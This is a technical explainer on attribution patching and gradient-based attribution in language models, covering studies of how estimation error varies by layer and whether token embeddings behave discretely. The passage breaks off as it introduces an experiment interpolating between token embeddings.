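# Why gradient-based attribution fails near the embedding layer of language models

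## What gradient-based attribution computes

Gradient-based attribution methods estimate how much each part of a neural network matters to a particular output. Because a network computes its output through a series of differentiable operations, each intermediate number has a slope, which is the rate at which the output would change if that number moved a little. Multiplying the slope by the size of a change gives an estimate of the change's effect. These methods are appealing for language models mostly because one backward pass computes the slopes for all parts of the network. However, a slope describes a single point, so the estimate can be inaccurate for the large changes that often interest researchers. This may matter most at the input end of the model, where tokens first become vectors.

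### From tokens to logits

A language model operates on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model on which much of this research began, has about 50,000 of them. The model first looks up each token of the prompt in an embedding matrix, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. That row is the token embedding, a vector of 768 learned numbers in GPT-2 Small. A token is an index into this matrix, and there is nothing between index 500 and index 501, so there is no derivative with respect to the index. The embedding is therefore the earliest point in the model where one can take a gradient.

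GPT-2 adds to each token embedding a second vector that encodes the position in the prompt. The sum is the starting value of the residual stream, a running total, one vector per position, to which every later layer adds its output. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers, and each contains an attention block of 12 heads followed by a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. If x is the residual stream at the start of a layer, the layer performs two additions, which *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) sets out for models that normalise before each block:

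x′ = x + Attention(Norm(x))

x″ = x′ + MLP(Norm(x′))

Attention moves information between positions. For each position, each head computes weights over that position and all earlier ones, then takes a weighted sum of transformed copies of their vectors ("values"). To compute the weights, the head takes dot products between a "query" vector at the current position and a "key" vector at each candidate position, then applies a softmax function to turn them into positive numbers that sum to one. A mask excludes later positions, so a token can influence only its own position and later ones.

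The MLP processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector x by one matrix, applies a fixed curved function g to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix: MLP(x) = g(xW₁)W₂. The outputs of g are the activations of the MLP's neurons. Layers are numbered from zero, so the first layer's MLP is MLP 0.

Normalisation rescales a vector before a block uses it. LayerNorm, which GPT-2 uses, subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and offset to each entry. Many newer models use RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes how LayerNorm, before the learned scale and offset, puts every vector on a sphere of radius √d, where d is the number of entries.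 Subtracting the mean removes the part of the vector that is the same in every entry, which usually changes its direction. The division then keeps the direction of what is left and discards its length.

After the last layer and a final normalisation, an unembedding matrix converts the vector at the last position into logits, one for each vocabulary entry, and a softmax turns these into probabilities for the next token. Much of this computation is linear. The residual stream is a sum, the matrices are linear maps, and so is an attention head if its attention weights are frozen. Any error in a linear estimate must therefore come from the nonlinear operations. *Attribution Patching* (Nanda, 2023) counts five of these: the attention softmax, the activation function in the MLPs, the multiplication of values by attention weights, normalisation, and the softmax at the output.

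### Two prompts and a metric

An attribution needs a comparison, usually between two prompts that differ in one detail. Without a comparison, the parts of a model that matter for the word "Mary" include everything that helps it produce English, a noun, or a name, when the researcher may only want to know how the model picked this name over another.

The standard example is indirect object identification, which *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied in GPT-2 Small. The prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" should continue with "Mary", the name that appears only once. Across 100,000 such prompts, the correct name's logit was 3.56 higher than the other name's on average, and it was the higher of the two 99.3% of the time. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) still uses the task to compare attribution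 methods, on four models from GPT-2 Small up to Llama-3.1-8B.

Nanda uses the sentence above as the clean prompt. His corrupted prompt is identical except that the second "John" becomes "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer. His metric is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", which is positive on the clean prompt and negative on the corrupted one. The subtraction cancels anything in the model that raises both names equally, such as the circuitry that detects that a name should come next. The output softmax also cancels, because the difference between two logits equals the difference between the two log probabilities. The metric still includes GPT-2 Small's bias toward "John", a more common token, which accounts for about 1 of a total difference of 3 in Nanda's example. He removes this bias by averaging over pairs with the names swapped.

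### Activation patching

With two prompts and a metric in hand, the direct way to find out whether a component matters is to interfere with it. Activation patching runs the model on one prompt, replaces the activation of a single component with the value that the component had on the other prompt, lets the rest of the model run on from there, and records how far the metric moves. The literature also knows the procedure as causal tracing, causal mediation analysis and interchange intervention. Write M(a) for the metric as a function of one component's activation a, with the prompt and everything else upstream held fixed. If the replacement value is a + δ, then

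true effect = M(a + δ) − M(a)

and δ is the step.

Nanda applied the method to the residual stream of GPT-2 Small, patching the clean vector into the corrupted run at each layer and position in turn. In the early layers, only the position of the altered name had a large effect. Around layers 7 and 8, the effect moved to the final position and stayed there. Positions before the altered name could have no effect, because the causal mask keeps their activations identical in the two runs, which makes the step there zero.

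The direction of the patch changes what the result means. Putting clean activations into the corrupted run, as Nanda mostly does, finds components that suffice to restore the clean answer. The Google DeepMind study *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) instead puts corrupted activations into the clean run, which finds components whose loss does damage. The two methods can give different results. If either of two components is enough to produce the answer, restoring one brings the answer back, but corrupting one does nothing because the other still produces it. If the answer requires both, restoring one does nothing, but corrupting one loses the answer.

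This ambiguity disappears at the token embedding. The two prompts differ in one token, so inserting the clean embedding at that position in the corrupted run exactly reproduces the clean run. The true effect is the metric on the clean prompt minus the metric on the corrupted prompt, and reversing the patch only flips its sign. If both prompts matched the average that Wang and colleagues measured, the metric would rise from −3.56 to 3.56, a change of about 7. We can therefore check an estimate at the embedding against the true effect without a patching experiment.

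### The linear estimate

Activation patching needs a fresh forward pass for every component. Attribution patching avoids this by replacing the model, for the purpose of the estimate, with its tangent. The Taylor expansion of the metric around the current activation is

M(a + δ) = M(a) + ∇M(a) · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + …

where ∇M(a) is the gradient, one partial derivative for each number in the activation, and H is the matrix of second derivatives. Dropping everything after the linear term and moving M(a) to the left leaves

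estimated effect = ∇M(a) · δ

For a residual-stream vector in GPT-2 Small, gradient-based attribution multiplies each of the 768 derivatives of the metric by the corresponding difference in activation and adds up the products. The error is the sum of the higher-order terms that the first-order Taylor expansion drops. It is zero when the metric is a linear function of the activation along the step, and for small steps it grows with the square of the step's length.

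Attribution patching saves computation because a single backward pass gives the derivative of the metric with respect to every intermediate activation. Training uses these derivatives to compute gradients for the model's parameters, whereas attribution patching uses them directly. The method runs one forward pass on each prompt to record the activations, and one backward pass on the prompt that receives the patch to get the gradients. For each component, it then subtracts the receiving prompt's activation from the other prompt's, multiplies the difference by the gradient element by element, and sums the products.

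Nanda calculates how much compute attribution patching saves in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1,200 attention heads. Patching every head at every position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes. Attribution patching takes about as much compute as four forward passes, counting a backward pass as two, so it uses roughly 30,000 times less. Exhaustive patching is infeasible for single neurons. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters.

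Linear estimates are fast to compute, and they also add within a layer. The estimate for an attention block is the sum of the estimates for its heads, and the estimate for an MLP is the sum of the estimates for its neurons. Estimates for components in different layers don't add this way, because later components depend on earlier ones. True effects may not add even within a layer. For example, two activations may matter only in combination, and the gradient at the starting point doesn't capture that interaction.

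The choice of metric can also make the method fail completely. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2024) identifies this problem with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common measure of how far a patched model's output distribution has moved from the original. Before any patch, the divergence is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is also zero and every component receives an estimate of zero. The logit difference has no such minimum at the starting point, which is another reason it is popular.

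### Scores for input tokens

Arora and colleagues remark that researchers in mechanistic interpretability had rediscovered and renamed "input times gradient", a technique from earlier work on explaining which parts of an input drive a prediction. In language models, the earlier methods score tokens using gradients at the token embeddings. Each token's gradient has as many entries as its embedding, so some rule has to reduce it to one number, and the two common rules measure different things.

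The gradient norm is the length of the gradient vector, ‖∇M(x)‖, where x is the token's embedding. With Euclidean length, it equals the slope of the metric in the steepest direction, so it measures how sensitive the output is to a tiny change in the embedding in that direction. The score is never negative and does not depend on which token might replace the original. Ferrando and colleagues also describe a contrastive form, which takes the gradient of the difference between two logits and so measures the sensitivity of the choice between two continuations.

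Gradient × input is the dot product ∇M(x) · x, a signed score that depends on the token's actual embedding x as well as the gradient. Replacing x with the zero vector is a step of δ = −x, so the score is a linear estimate of how much the metric M would fall after that replacement. Attribution patching at the embedding replaces x with the embedding x′ of a particular token instead, and its score, ∇M(x) · (x′ − x), is a linear estimate of the resulting change in the metric.

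Gradient norm and gradient × input can give very different scores for the same token. Suppose the gradient is (3, 0) and the embedding is (0, 5). The gradient norm is 3, so the metric is sensitive to this token, but gradient × input is 0 because the embedding is orthogonal to the gradient. If the token is replaced with one whose embedding is (2, 5), the estimated effect is 6. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) similarly distinguishes a model's sensitivity to an input from the input's saliency, which is its marginal effect on the prediction. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) illustrates the difference between local and global attribution with two investments. The local score shows that additional money in one would return about ten times as much as additional money in the other, but it doesn't show how much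 of the present return each has earned.

A gradient measures exactly how sensitive a metric is to a value, but gives only a linear estimate of the effect of replacing that value. The accuracy of the estimate depends on the function and the size of the step. For example, the metric M(a) = a² has gradient 2a, which is 2 at a = 1. For a step of 0.1, the estimated effect is 0.2 and the true effect is 1.21 − 1 = 0.21, so the estimate is about 5% too low. For a step of 3, the estimate is 6 and the true effect is 16 − 1 = 15, so the estimate is 60% too low. In both cases the error is δ², where δ is the step.

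The estimate can also be too large in magnitude, even between the same two endpoints. For the longer step in reverse, from a = 4 to a = 1, the gradient is 8, so the estimate is −24, while the true effect is −15. A step of −2 from a = 1 to a = −1 gives an estimate of −4, but the metric has the same value at both points, so the true effect is zero. Functions with flat stretches cause the opposite problem. The gradient is zero where the function is flat, so the estimate is zero even if the output is very different at the other endpoint. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) addresses this with integrated gradients, which average the gradients along the path between the endpoints.

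Nanda found the gradient-based estimate poor for the residual stream and MLP 0 of GPT-2 Small. He also guessed that patching at the embedding "will likely work terribly", because the inputs are discrete and he doubted that the embedding has anything close to a linear or continuous structure. He labelled this and his other guesses "wild speculations, with some limited empirical backing".

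## How large the error is, layer by layer

Five studies since 2023 show how the accuracy of attribution patching varies with depth. In GPT-2 Small, Pythia-70M and Gemma-1 2B, the estimates were poor in or near the first layers. In GPT-2 Small, estimates for the residual stream were also poor near the output. In Pythia-410M, the attention heads with the least reliable estimates were in the middle of the network. The pattern differed between two robot-control models. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the studies patched and how they measured error. None of the five reports a separate error for the token embedding.

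### Blocks and heads in GPT-2 Small

Nanda ran both methods on his John and Mary prompts and plotted each component's true effect against its estimated effect. He began with the largest components, which were the residual stream at each layer and the output of each attention block and MLP. The estimates were poor for the residual stream and MLP 0, but good for every other block. They were also good for individual heads and for their queries, keys, values and attention weights. Patching a head at one position at a time gave much the same result as patching it at all positions together.

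He presents these results as scatter plots. Zhang and Wang (2026) measured the error on the same model and task in *When Attribution Patching Lies*. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error was 18% of the range of true effects. The 20 heads with the largest estimated effects, out of 144 in the model, included 95% of the heads with the largest true effects. One head in layer 4 ranked 7th by true effect but 27th by estimate, because its estimate was 4.4 times too low. Their metric was the log probability of the correct name, which adds a nonlinear operation, the output softmax, so the errors may have been smaller with Nanda's logit difference.

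In the residual stream, the estimates also failed near the final layer, so depth alone does not explain the result. Nanda had expected patches there to work almost perfectly, because little remains after that point except a linear map to the logits. He blames LayerNorm for the failure. The first layer stood out from the rest only among the MLPs.

The MLP results also help show whether the error comes from the gradient or the step. An MLP adds its output to the residual stream, so the gradient for that output is identical to the gradient for the stream at the end of that layer. In the layers after layer 0, the same gradient gives good estimates when we multiply it by the MLP's step and poor estimates when we multiply it by the step of the whole stream, so the difference must come from the step. In layer 0, both steps give poor estimates.

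Nanda found that even poor estimates for the residual stream roughly showed how the true effects varied by layer and position. He recommends using attribution patching to filter components first, then checking the highest-scoring ones with activation patching. Underestimates do more harm than overestimates in this procedure, because the second step skips components that scored near zero.

His experiment also produced overestimates, which came from backup heads. If a head that copies the correct name stops working, backup heads in later layers compensate by adjusting their attention, so the true effect of patching the first head can be small. This compensation is nonlinear and cancels the change only over the full step, so the slope at the starting point can still be large. Attribution patching then marks the first head as important.

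Nanda's guess about the embedding belongs to a longer list of speculations about where the method would fail. The embedding appears there as a special case of the early layers of circuits in which many layers build on one another, a circuit being a set of components that together perform a task. The list also includes:

- circuits that depend on a few MLPs, which are more likely to be saturated
- attention weights that start very close to zero or one
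- effects that require several variables to change together
- large activations such as the residual stream

He expected good estimates near the end of a circuit, for heads that mainly move information between positions, for small patches to a single head or neuron, and for moderate changes, such as an attention weight going from 0.3 to 0.7. A circuit can end before the model does. If the metric is the activation of a neuron in layer 5, for example, layer 4 is close to the end.

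### Sparse autoencoder features in Pythia-70M

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, made a similar comparison with much smaller components. Their model, Pythia-70M, has six layers. For each attention output, MLP output and residual stream, they trained a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites an activation x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

x = Σ fᵢvᵢ + b + ε

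Here vᵢ is the direction of feature i, fᵢ is the strength of that feature, b is a constant vector and ε is the part that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Changing one feature's strength from fᵢ to fᵢ′ moves the activation by (fᵢ′ − fᵢ)vᵢ, so

estimated effect = (fᵢ′ − fᵢ)(∇M · vᵢ)

The task was to choose between a singular and a plural verb after a prompt such as "The athlete that the managers like". The prompts came in pairs that differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural, and the metric was the difference in log probability between the two verb forms. Marks and colleagues patched values from the second prompt into the run on the first. They plotted estimated against true effects for 30 inputs, with one point for each feature and each reconstruction error ε at each position.

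Attribution patching's estimates were generally close to the true effects, but they were too low for MLP 0 and the residual stream in early layers. As with Nanda's results, the evidence consists of scatter plots, so there is no single figure for the size of the underestimate.

Splitting MLP 0's output into features may do little to avoid the problem that Nanda found, because few features are active at once. Its autoencoder had only 5 active features on average, compared with 69 to 160 in the autoencoders for the later MLPs. Replacing one token may therefore move a large share of MLP 0's output through one or two features, so the step along a single feature may still be large. This does not explain the underestimates in the early residual stream, where about as many features were active as in most later layers.

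Marks and colleagues also tested a form of integrated gradients. They averaged the gradients at ten evenly spaced points between the two activations, then multiplied the average by the difference between them. This made the estimates for MLP 0 and the early residual stream significantly more accurate, and they used it for the rest of their work. Some improvement was expected, because averaging over infinitely many points would give the exact effect of a single component. The clear improvement with only ten points suggests that the gradient at the starting activation is unrepresentative of the gradients at the other points, and that the gradients vary smoothly enough for ten points to give a good estimate of their average.

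The improvement requires more computation. Components can share the computation for the ten points only if they do not feed into one another, so the extra work grows with both the number of points and the number of successive components in the model. This was practical for Marks and colleagues because their model was small.

### Features in Gemma-1 2B

*Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning* (Kharlapenko, Shabalin et al., 2025) applied the same approach to Gemma-1 2B, which has 18 layers and about 30 times as many parameters. The prompts taught the model a simple task by example, as in "hot → cold, big → small, fast →". The tasks included antonyms, translation, verb tenses and country capitals.

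Kharlapenko and colleagues treated a feature as one component across all tokens of the same type, such as all the arrows in a prompt. To find its true effect, they switched the feature off on those tokens and measured the change in the metric. They then calculated the correlation between true and estimated effects for each layer, averaged over tasks. This correlation was relatively low before layer 6. For features of attention outputs and MLPs, it became adequate only in the last third of the model. Largely for this reason, they restricted their search for circuits to layers 10 to 17.

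They describe layer 6 as much deeper than the corresponding point in Pythia-70M, which they give as layer 2. But both are a third of the way up their models, at layer 6 of 18 and layer 2 of 6. The comparison is loose because Marks and colleagues name no layer at which the estimates become good. They began part of their evaluation at layer 2, but they say this is because earlier components respond to specific tokens, which differ between the prompts used to find a circuit and those used to test it.

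Kharlapenko and colleagues suggest three possible causes for the low correlations: the quality of their autoencoders, the greater complexity of the tasks, and the grouping of tokens by type. Grouping could create an error that single-position patches do not have. The estimate for a group is the sum of the linear estimates for each token, but the true effect comes from switching the feature off on all the tokens at once. If the model can read the task from any of several arrows, switching off one may have little effect, while switching off all of them may have a large one. The paper did not test the three causes separately, so the low correlation in early layers does not show how much depth alone affects the estimate for a single patch.

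### Attention heads in Pythia-410M

The main evidence for large errors in the middle of a network comes from Zhang and Wang, who studied the indirect object task in Pythia-410M, a 24-layer model. They plot a reliability score by layer instead of the measured error. The score predicts the relative error from the curvature of the metric along the step, and a high score marks an estimate as untrustworthy. Among the heads in the top quarter by true effect, the score was highest in layers 11 to 15, which Zhang and Wang identify as the layers that carry out the task. They state that attribution patching's errors were also largest there.

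The score is only a rough guide to the error. Across 3,600 measurements on heads and MLP neurons in Pythia-410M, its rank correlation with the true relative error was 0.48. At a cut-off of 0.3, it flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than 50%, but only 36% of the estimates it flagged had errors that large.

The score may be even less dependable on this task. It uses only the second-order term of the Taylor expansion, which Zhang and Wang also add to the linear estimate as a correction. The correction reduced the error in 13 of the 14 combinations of model and task they tried. The exception was the indirect object task in Pythia-410M, which is the case shown in the plot by layer. There the correction raised the error from 22% to 47%, so the second-order term described the error poorly.

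A separate measurement in GPT-2 Small somewhat supports the view that early layers are harder to approximate. Zhang and Wang estimated how quickly the curvature changes along the step for each head. The median was 0.065 in layer 0, between 0.001 and 0.002 in the middle layers, and 0.0001 in layer 11. They suggest that the structure of the embedding causes the high value in layer 0, but they did not test this. They found no such trend across the 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B, where the medians stayed between about 0.0001 and 0.0009, with occasional spikes. These figures concern the error that remains after a second-order correction, so they do not show that the linear estimate itself was worst in layer 0.

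### Robot-control models

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026) compares the two methods in vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements for a robot. Both models studied, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, combine a vision-language model with a second transformer, the action expert, which generates the movements. Wulff and Cangelosi changed the instruction, for example by replacing a word with a synonym, reversing a direction ("left" to "right") or deleting the text. They patched the attention block's output in the layers of the action expert. The metric was the training loss, which measures how far the model's prediction is from a recorded demonstration.

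In GR00T N1.7, the correlation between estimated and true effects was 0.946. Most of the instruction's effect in this model occurred in layers 0 to 10 of 32, so the agreement covers early layers of the action expert as well as late ones. In π0.5, the correlation was 0.089, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Wulff and Cangelosi give two conflicting accounts of the pattern across the layers of π0.5. In one passage, they place the largest underestimates in early layers (0, 1 and 5) and explain them by the number of nonlinear operations between those layers and the output. Their conclusion also singles out the early layers. In another passage, they write that, leaving aside reversed directions, the estimates follow the true effects reasonably well in early layers and fall further below them in later ones. Without the reversed directions, the correlation was still only 0.097,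 although the rank correlation rose from 0.097 to 0.251. The results for π0.5 show that attribution patching can fail across a whole module, but they are weak evidence for any trend with depth.

Reversed directions produced the worst errors. In layers 2, 3, 5 and 14 of π0.5, the estimated effects were between 0.0002 and 0.0013, whereas the true effects ranged from about −0.05 to −0.35. The estimates had the wrong sign and were at least 38 times too small in magnitude. Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that these layers respond to a reversed direction through a threshold or saturation, which would not show up in the slope at the starting point.

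### Why the results differ

The five studies differ in nearly every choice that could affect the outcome.

| Study | Model | Component | Evidence | Poorest estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanda | GPT-2 Small, 12 layers | Residual stream, block outputs, heads | Scatter plots | Residual stream, including near the output; MLP 0 |
| Marks and colleagues | Pythia-70M, 6 layers | Features at one position | Scatter plots | MLP 0; early residual stream |
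| Kharlapenko and colleagues | Gemma-1 2B, 18 layers | Features grouped by token type | Correlation in each layer | Before layer 6 |
| Zhang and Wang | Pythia-410M, 24 layers | Heads with large effects | Predicted relative error | Layers 11 to 15 |
| Wulff and Cangelosi | Action experts of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 | Attention outputs | Correlation over layers and instructions | Most of π0.5; no clear failure in GR00T N1.7 |

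Findings about early layers seem to conflict largely because they cover different types of component. Nanda found that the estimates failed in the residual stream and MLP 0 but were good for heads throughout GPT-2 Small. The plot for Pythia-410M contains only heads, so its peak in the middle layers is compatible with poor estimates for MLP 0 in the same model. The plot also leaves out heads with small effects, so it gives little information about the first layers if few of their heads matter much for the task.

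A layer's position in the network can also differ from its position in the circuit. The heads in layers 11 to 15 of Pythia-410M contribute much to the choice of a name, which may involve attention weights that switch from near zero to near one. If so, the problem would be saturation, another entry on Nanda's list, and the layer number would be incidental. Zhang and Wang do not report these heads' attention weights, so this explanation is a guess.

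Absolute and relative error can rank components differently. Suppose one component has a true effect of 2 and an estimate of 1.5, and another has a true effect of 0.02 and an estimate of 0.01. The first has the larger absolute error (0.5 against 0.01) and would lie visibly off the diagonal in a scatter plot, but the second has the larger relative error (50% against 25%). A reliability score that divides by the estimated effect would tend to flag the second component, although that component hardly affects the output.

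Multiplying every estimate in a layer by the same positive number doesn't change the correlation. If every estimate were exactly one third of the true effect, the correlation would be perfect even though every estimate was too low. The underestimates in Pythia-70M and the low correlations in Gemma-1 2B may therefore be different kinds of failure. Uniform underestimates make the whole layer look less important than it is, but they still rank the components within it correctly. A low correlation means that the ranking is unreliable too.

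The error also depends on the task. In Zhang and Wang's measurements on Pythia-410M, the average error for the five most important components was 22% on the indirect object task, 36% on completing a range of years, and 69% on completing factual statements. Part of this gap may come from the prompts, because Zhang and Wang replaced a token with a random one from the vocabulary in the last two tasks but swapped one name for another in the first. Since the error varies this much within a single model, comparing layers across models and tasks can't isolate the effect of depth.

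### Measurements at the embedding

Nanda's experiment probably included the embedding. In his activation patching, the patch at layer 0 replaces the residual stream before any attention block or MLP has added to it. The position vector is the same in both prompts, so this patch changes the residual stream by exactly the difference between the two token embeddings. If his comparison with attribution patching covered the same layers, some of the points in the residual stream plot represent patches at the embedding, but he does not discuss them separately.

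Marks and colleagues trained an autoencoder on the token embeddings of Pythia-70M, and some of its features appear in their circuits, but they do not discuss the accuracy of the estimates for these features separately. They use "layer 0 residual stream" to mean the output of the first layer, so "early residual stream" may not include the embeddings. Their closest result to a measurement at the embeddings is for MLP 0, where the estimates were too low. Pythia models run attention and the MLP in each layer in parallel, so the output of MLP 0 at each position depends only on the token embedding at that position.

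The other studies address the question less directly. Kharlapenko and colleagues report correlations by layer but give no separate value for the embedding. Zhang and Wang's layer profile covers only attention heads. Wulff and Cangelosi patched the action expert, which receives the instruction only after the vision-language model has processed it, so even layer 0 of the action expert is far from the token embeddings.

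Researchers could obtain the missing number with little compute by measuring the error at the embedding on thousands of prompt pairs, because finding the true effect there requires no patching experiment.

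## Token embeddings as a discrete set of points

Nanda makes the main argument for a large error at the token embedding in passing, while discussing MLP 0. There are only about 50,000 possible tokens, so the embeddings are presumably more discrete than continuous, and a linear approximation seems unlikely to work.

"Discrete" could mean that the model only ever receives vectors from its vocabulary table, that the nearest other token is far away, or that the output changes nonlinearly between one token's vector and another's. A linear estimate is wrong only if the third is true, and neither a finite vocabulary nor wide spacing guarantees that.

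### A finite vocabulary

If the metric is a linear function of the embedding, the estimate is exact for any vocabulary size and any distance between token embeddings, so a finite vocabulary does not by itself imply that the estimate is wrong.

Activations in later layers can also be limited to a finite set of values. If we fix every token in a GPT-2 prompt except one, that token has 50,257 possible values, so every activation in every layer has at most 50,257 too. The output of a head in layer 9 is then just as discrete as the embedding, yet Nanda's estimates for heads were good. The embedding differs only when the rest of the prompt varies. A token has the same embedding in every prompt, while later activations depend on the context, so training covers the space around those activations much more densely.

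GPT-2 adds one of 1,024 position vectors to each token embedding before the first layer, so that layer can receive about 51 million different sums. Nanda believes that OpenAI trained GPT-2 with dropout, which randomly sets some numbers to zero during training. If OpenAI applied dropout to the embeddings, the first layer also processed many altered vectors that match no token.

### What discreteness permits

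A finite vocabulary does leave room for error, because training checks the model's outputs only at the inputs that occur. The slopes at those inputs can be almost anything. Put the tokens at the integers on a line and compare two functions:

f(e) = e

g(e) = e + sin(2πe)

The sine is zero at every integer, so f and g are equal at every token, and no training text could distinguish them. But the slope of f is 1, and the slope of g is 1 + 2π cos(2πe), which is about 7.3 at every integer. Replacing token 2 with token 3 raises both functions by 1. The linear estimate of this change is exact for f but about 7.3 times the actual change for g.

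The error can also go the other way. If we multiply the sine by a constant c, the slope at the tokens becomes 1 + 2πc, which can be any number. With c = −1/(2π), the slope is zero at every token, and so is the estimate for every replacement. With a more negative c, the estimate has the wrong sign. Discreteness therefore allows errors of any size in either direction, but it does not predict the underestimates that Marks and colleagues found for MLP 0.

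Real networks are unlikely to behave like g, though this is an argument and not a measured result. A language model has a limited number of parameters, shares them among all tokens, and builds its function from mostly smooth operations. A separate bend in every gap between tokens would use some of the model's capacity without lowering the training loss. However, the loss doesn't penalise such bends either, so a network could still behave like g.

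Training also moves the embeddings in small steps. Each step follows the gradient at the token's current vector, so it reliably lowers the loss only if that gradient is accurate over the length of the step. The function g would meet this condition, since a step of 0.01 from e = 0 raises g by 0.0728, as the gradient predicts. Small training steps rule out bends on the scale of those steps, but attribution patching requires the gradient to be accurate over the whole distance between two tokens.

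Training might even flatten the function around each token. Where the function is steep, every small update to a token's embedding changes the output a lot. In GPT-2, the embeddings also move for reasons unrelated to their role as inputs, because the model uses the same matrix to compute its logits. If training made the output less sensitive to these movements, the slopes at the tokens would be low, and linear estimates there would be too small. This is speculation, but it would fit the underestimates for MLP 0.

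### Distances between tokens

The distance between two tokens matters only in relation to how quickly the metric bends. Suppose we multiply every embedding by ten and divide the weights that read the embeddings by ten. All distances grow tenfold, but the gradients shrink tenfold and the estimates and true effects stay the same. So "far away" needs a yardstick, and the simplest available one is the length of the embeddings. For two vectors of equal length R whose cosine similarity is c,

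distance = R√(2 − 2c)

A rough, informal estimate of c comes from the forum thread *Understand IOI in GPT-Neo*, where one participant gives an average cosine similarity of 0.225 between pairs of token embeddings in GPT-2 Small. If the embeddings all had length R, two typical tokens would be about 1.24R apart, so swapping one for the other would be a larger change than deleting one.

Related tokens are closer, but not by much. *Copy Suppression* (2023) studies a head in GPT-2 Small that lowers the logits of tokens already in the prompt. In some cases the head most strongly affects a close variant of the earlier token, such as "prison" after "prisons". The average cosine similarity between the tokens in these pairs was 0.520. If this figure refers to the token embeddings, the paired tokens are still about 0.98R apart.

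Cosine similarity can be misleading, as it is for GPT-Neo 125M, a model of similar size. Its average similarity in the thread was 0.960 at first and 0.93 in a later calculation. At 0.93, typical tokens would be only 0.37R apart. The similarity was high because all the embeddings share a large constant vector. The embeddings had an average length of 11.4, and their mean vector had a length of 11. Subtracting this vector reduced the average similarity to 0.0024. Adding the same vector to every token doesn't change the distances between them, so GPT-Neo's tokens are no more continuous than GPT-2's.

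### The shape of the vocabulary

*Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis* (Robinson, Dey and Chiang, 2025) is the most detailed study of how the vectors are arranged. The manifold hypothesis holds that data such as token embeddings lie near a manifold, which is a smooth shape that has the same number of dimensions everywhere and looks flat up close, like the surface of a sphere.

The test counts the tokens within a distance r of a given token. On a flat sheet, doubling r multiplies the count by four. In d dimensions it multiplies the count by 2ᵈ, so a plot of the logarithm of the count against the logarithm of r is a straight line with slope d. A statistically significant change of slope at a short enough distance is evidence that the tokens do not lie on a manifold with low curvature.

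Robinson and colleagues also test a looser hypothesis, the fibre bundle hypothesis, which allows the slope to fall as r grows. For example, a long, thin tube is three-dimensional from close up but looks like a line from further away. A significant rise in the slope also contradicts this hypothesis. For the dollar sign in GPT-2, the slope changed at distances of about 3.8 and 4.0, but neither change was significant at their threshold of 0.001.

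They ran the tests on every token in four models.

| Model | Tokens in vocabulary | Tokens that reject a manifold | Median dimension, smaller radius | Median dimension, larger radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 389 | 14 |
| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 33 | 4,096 | 11 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 40 | 48 | 6 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 108 | 5 |

GPT-2 also had 12 rejections of the fibre bundle hypothesis at smaller radii and 7 at larger ones. Llemma and Mistral had three or fewer in total, and Pythia had none.

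The rejections cover only 0.10% to 0.14% of each vocabulary, about what a threshold of 0.001 would produce by chance if applied to every token without correction. However, the researchers state that their p-values account for multiple testing, and the smallest, between 5 × 10⁻⁹ and 3 × 10⁻⁷, are hard to attribute to chance. At least a few tokens therefore seem to have irregular surroundings. The test can't show that the other tokens lie on a manifold, because failing to reject a hypothesis doesn't confirm it. It also can't distinguish a true singularity, such as a sharp point, from a smooth surface with high curvature.

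The shape of the vocabulary does not determine the error of a linear estimate. The gradient at an embedding covers all 768 dimensions of GPT-2's embedding space, and the network can process any vector in that space, whether or not a token lies there. Every estimate would be exact if the metric were linear, even if the tokens formed a sharp point, and the estimates would be poor if the metric behaved like g, even if the tokens filled a flat sheet evenly. The shape matters more for methods that need a path through plausible inputs, because a smooth surface would contain such a path.

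Robinson and colleagues argue that irregularities affect outputs. They expect less stable responses to prompts that contain irregular tokens, but they did not measure this. They also prove that a generic transformer carries irregularities through to its output under certain conditions, including that the output is long enough. For GPT-2, this would take 1,038 output tokens using the small-radius dimension, more than its context window of 1,024, but only 38 using the large-radius dimension. The theorem concerns the shape of the set of outputs and does not bound how quickly a metric bends between tokens.

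Nanda also doubted that the embedding has a linear structure, which is a separate matter from smoothness. In many sets of word vectors, adding the difference between "woman" and "man" to "king" gives a vector near "queen". The informal post *simply reverse engineering gpt2 small layer 0 part 1* tested this in GPT-2 Small and found that the pattern was present but unreliable, and that the result tended to stay too close to "king". Even a perfect pattern would only mean that replacing "man" with "woman" changes the embedding by the same vector as replacing "king" with "queen". The later layers could still respond nonlinearly to that change.

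### Outputs between two tokens

Researchers can examine the space between tokens by feeding the model a vector that belongs to no token. In *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025) did this with six models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, including Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Mistral. They fed in points on the straight line from the embedding of "apples" to that of "bananas" and recorded the predicted next token for each.

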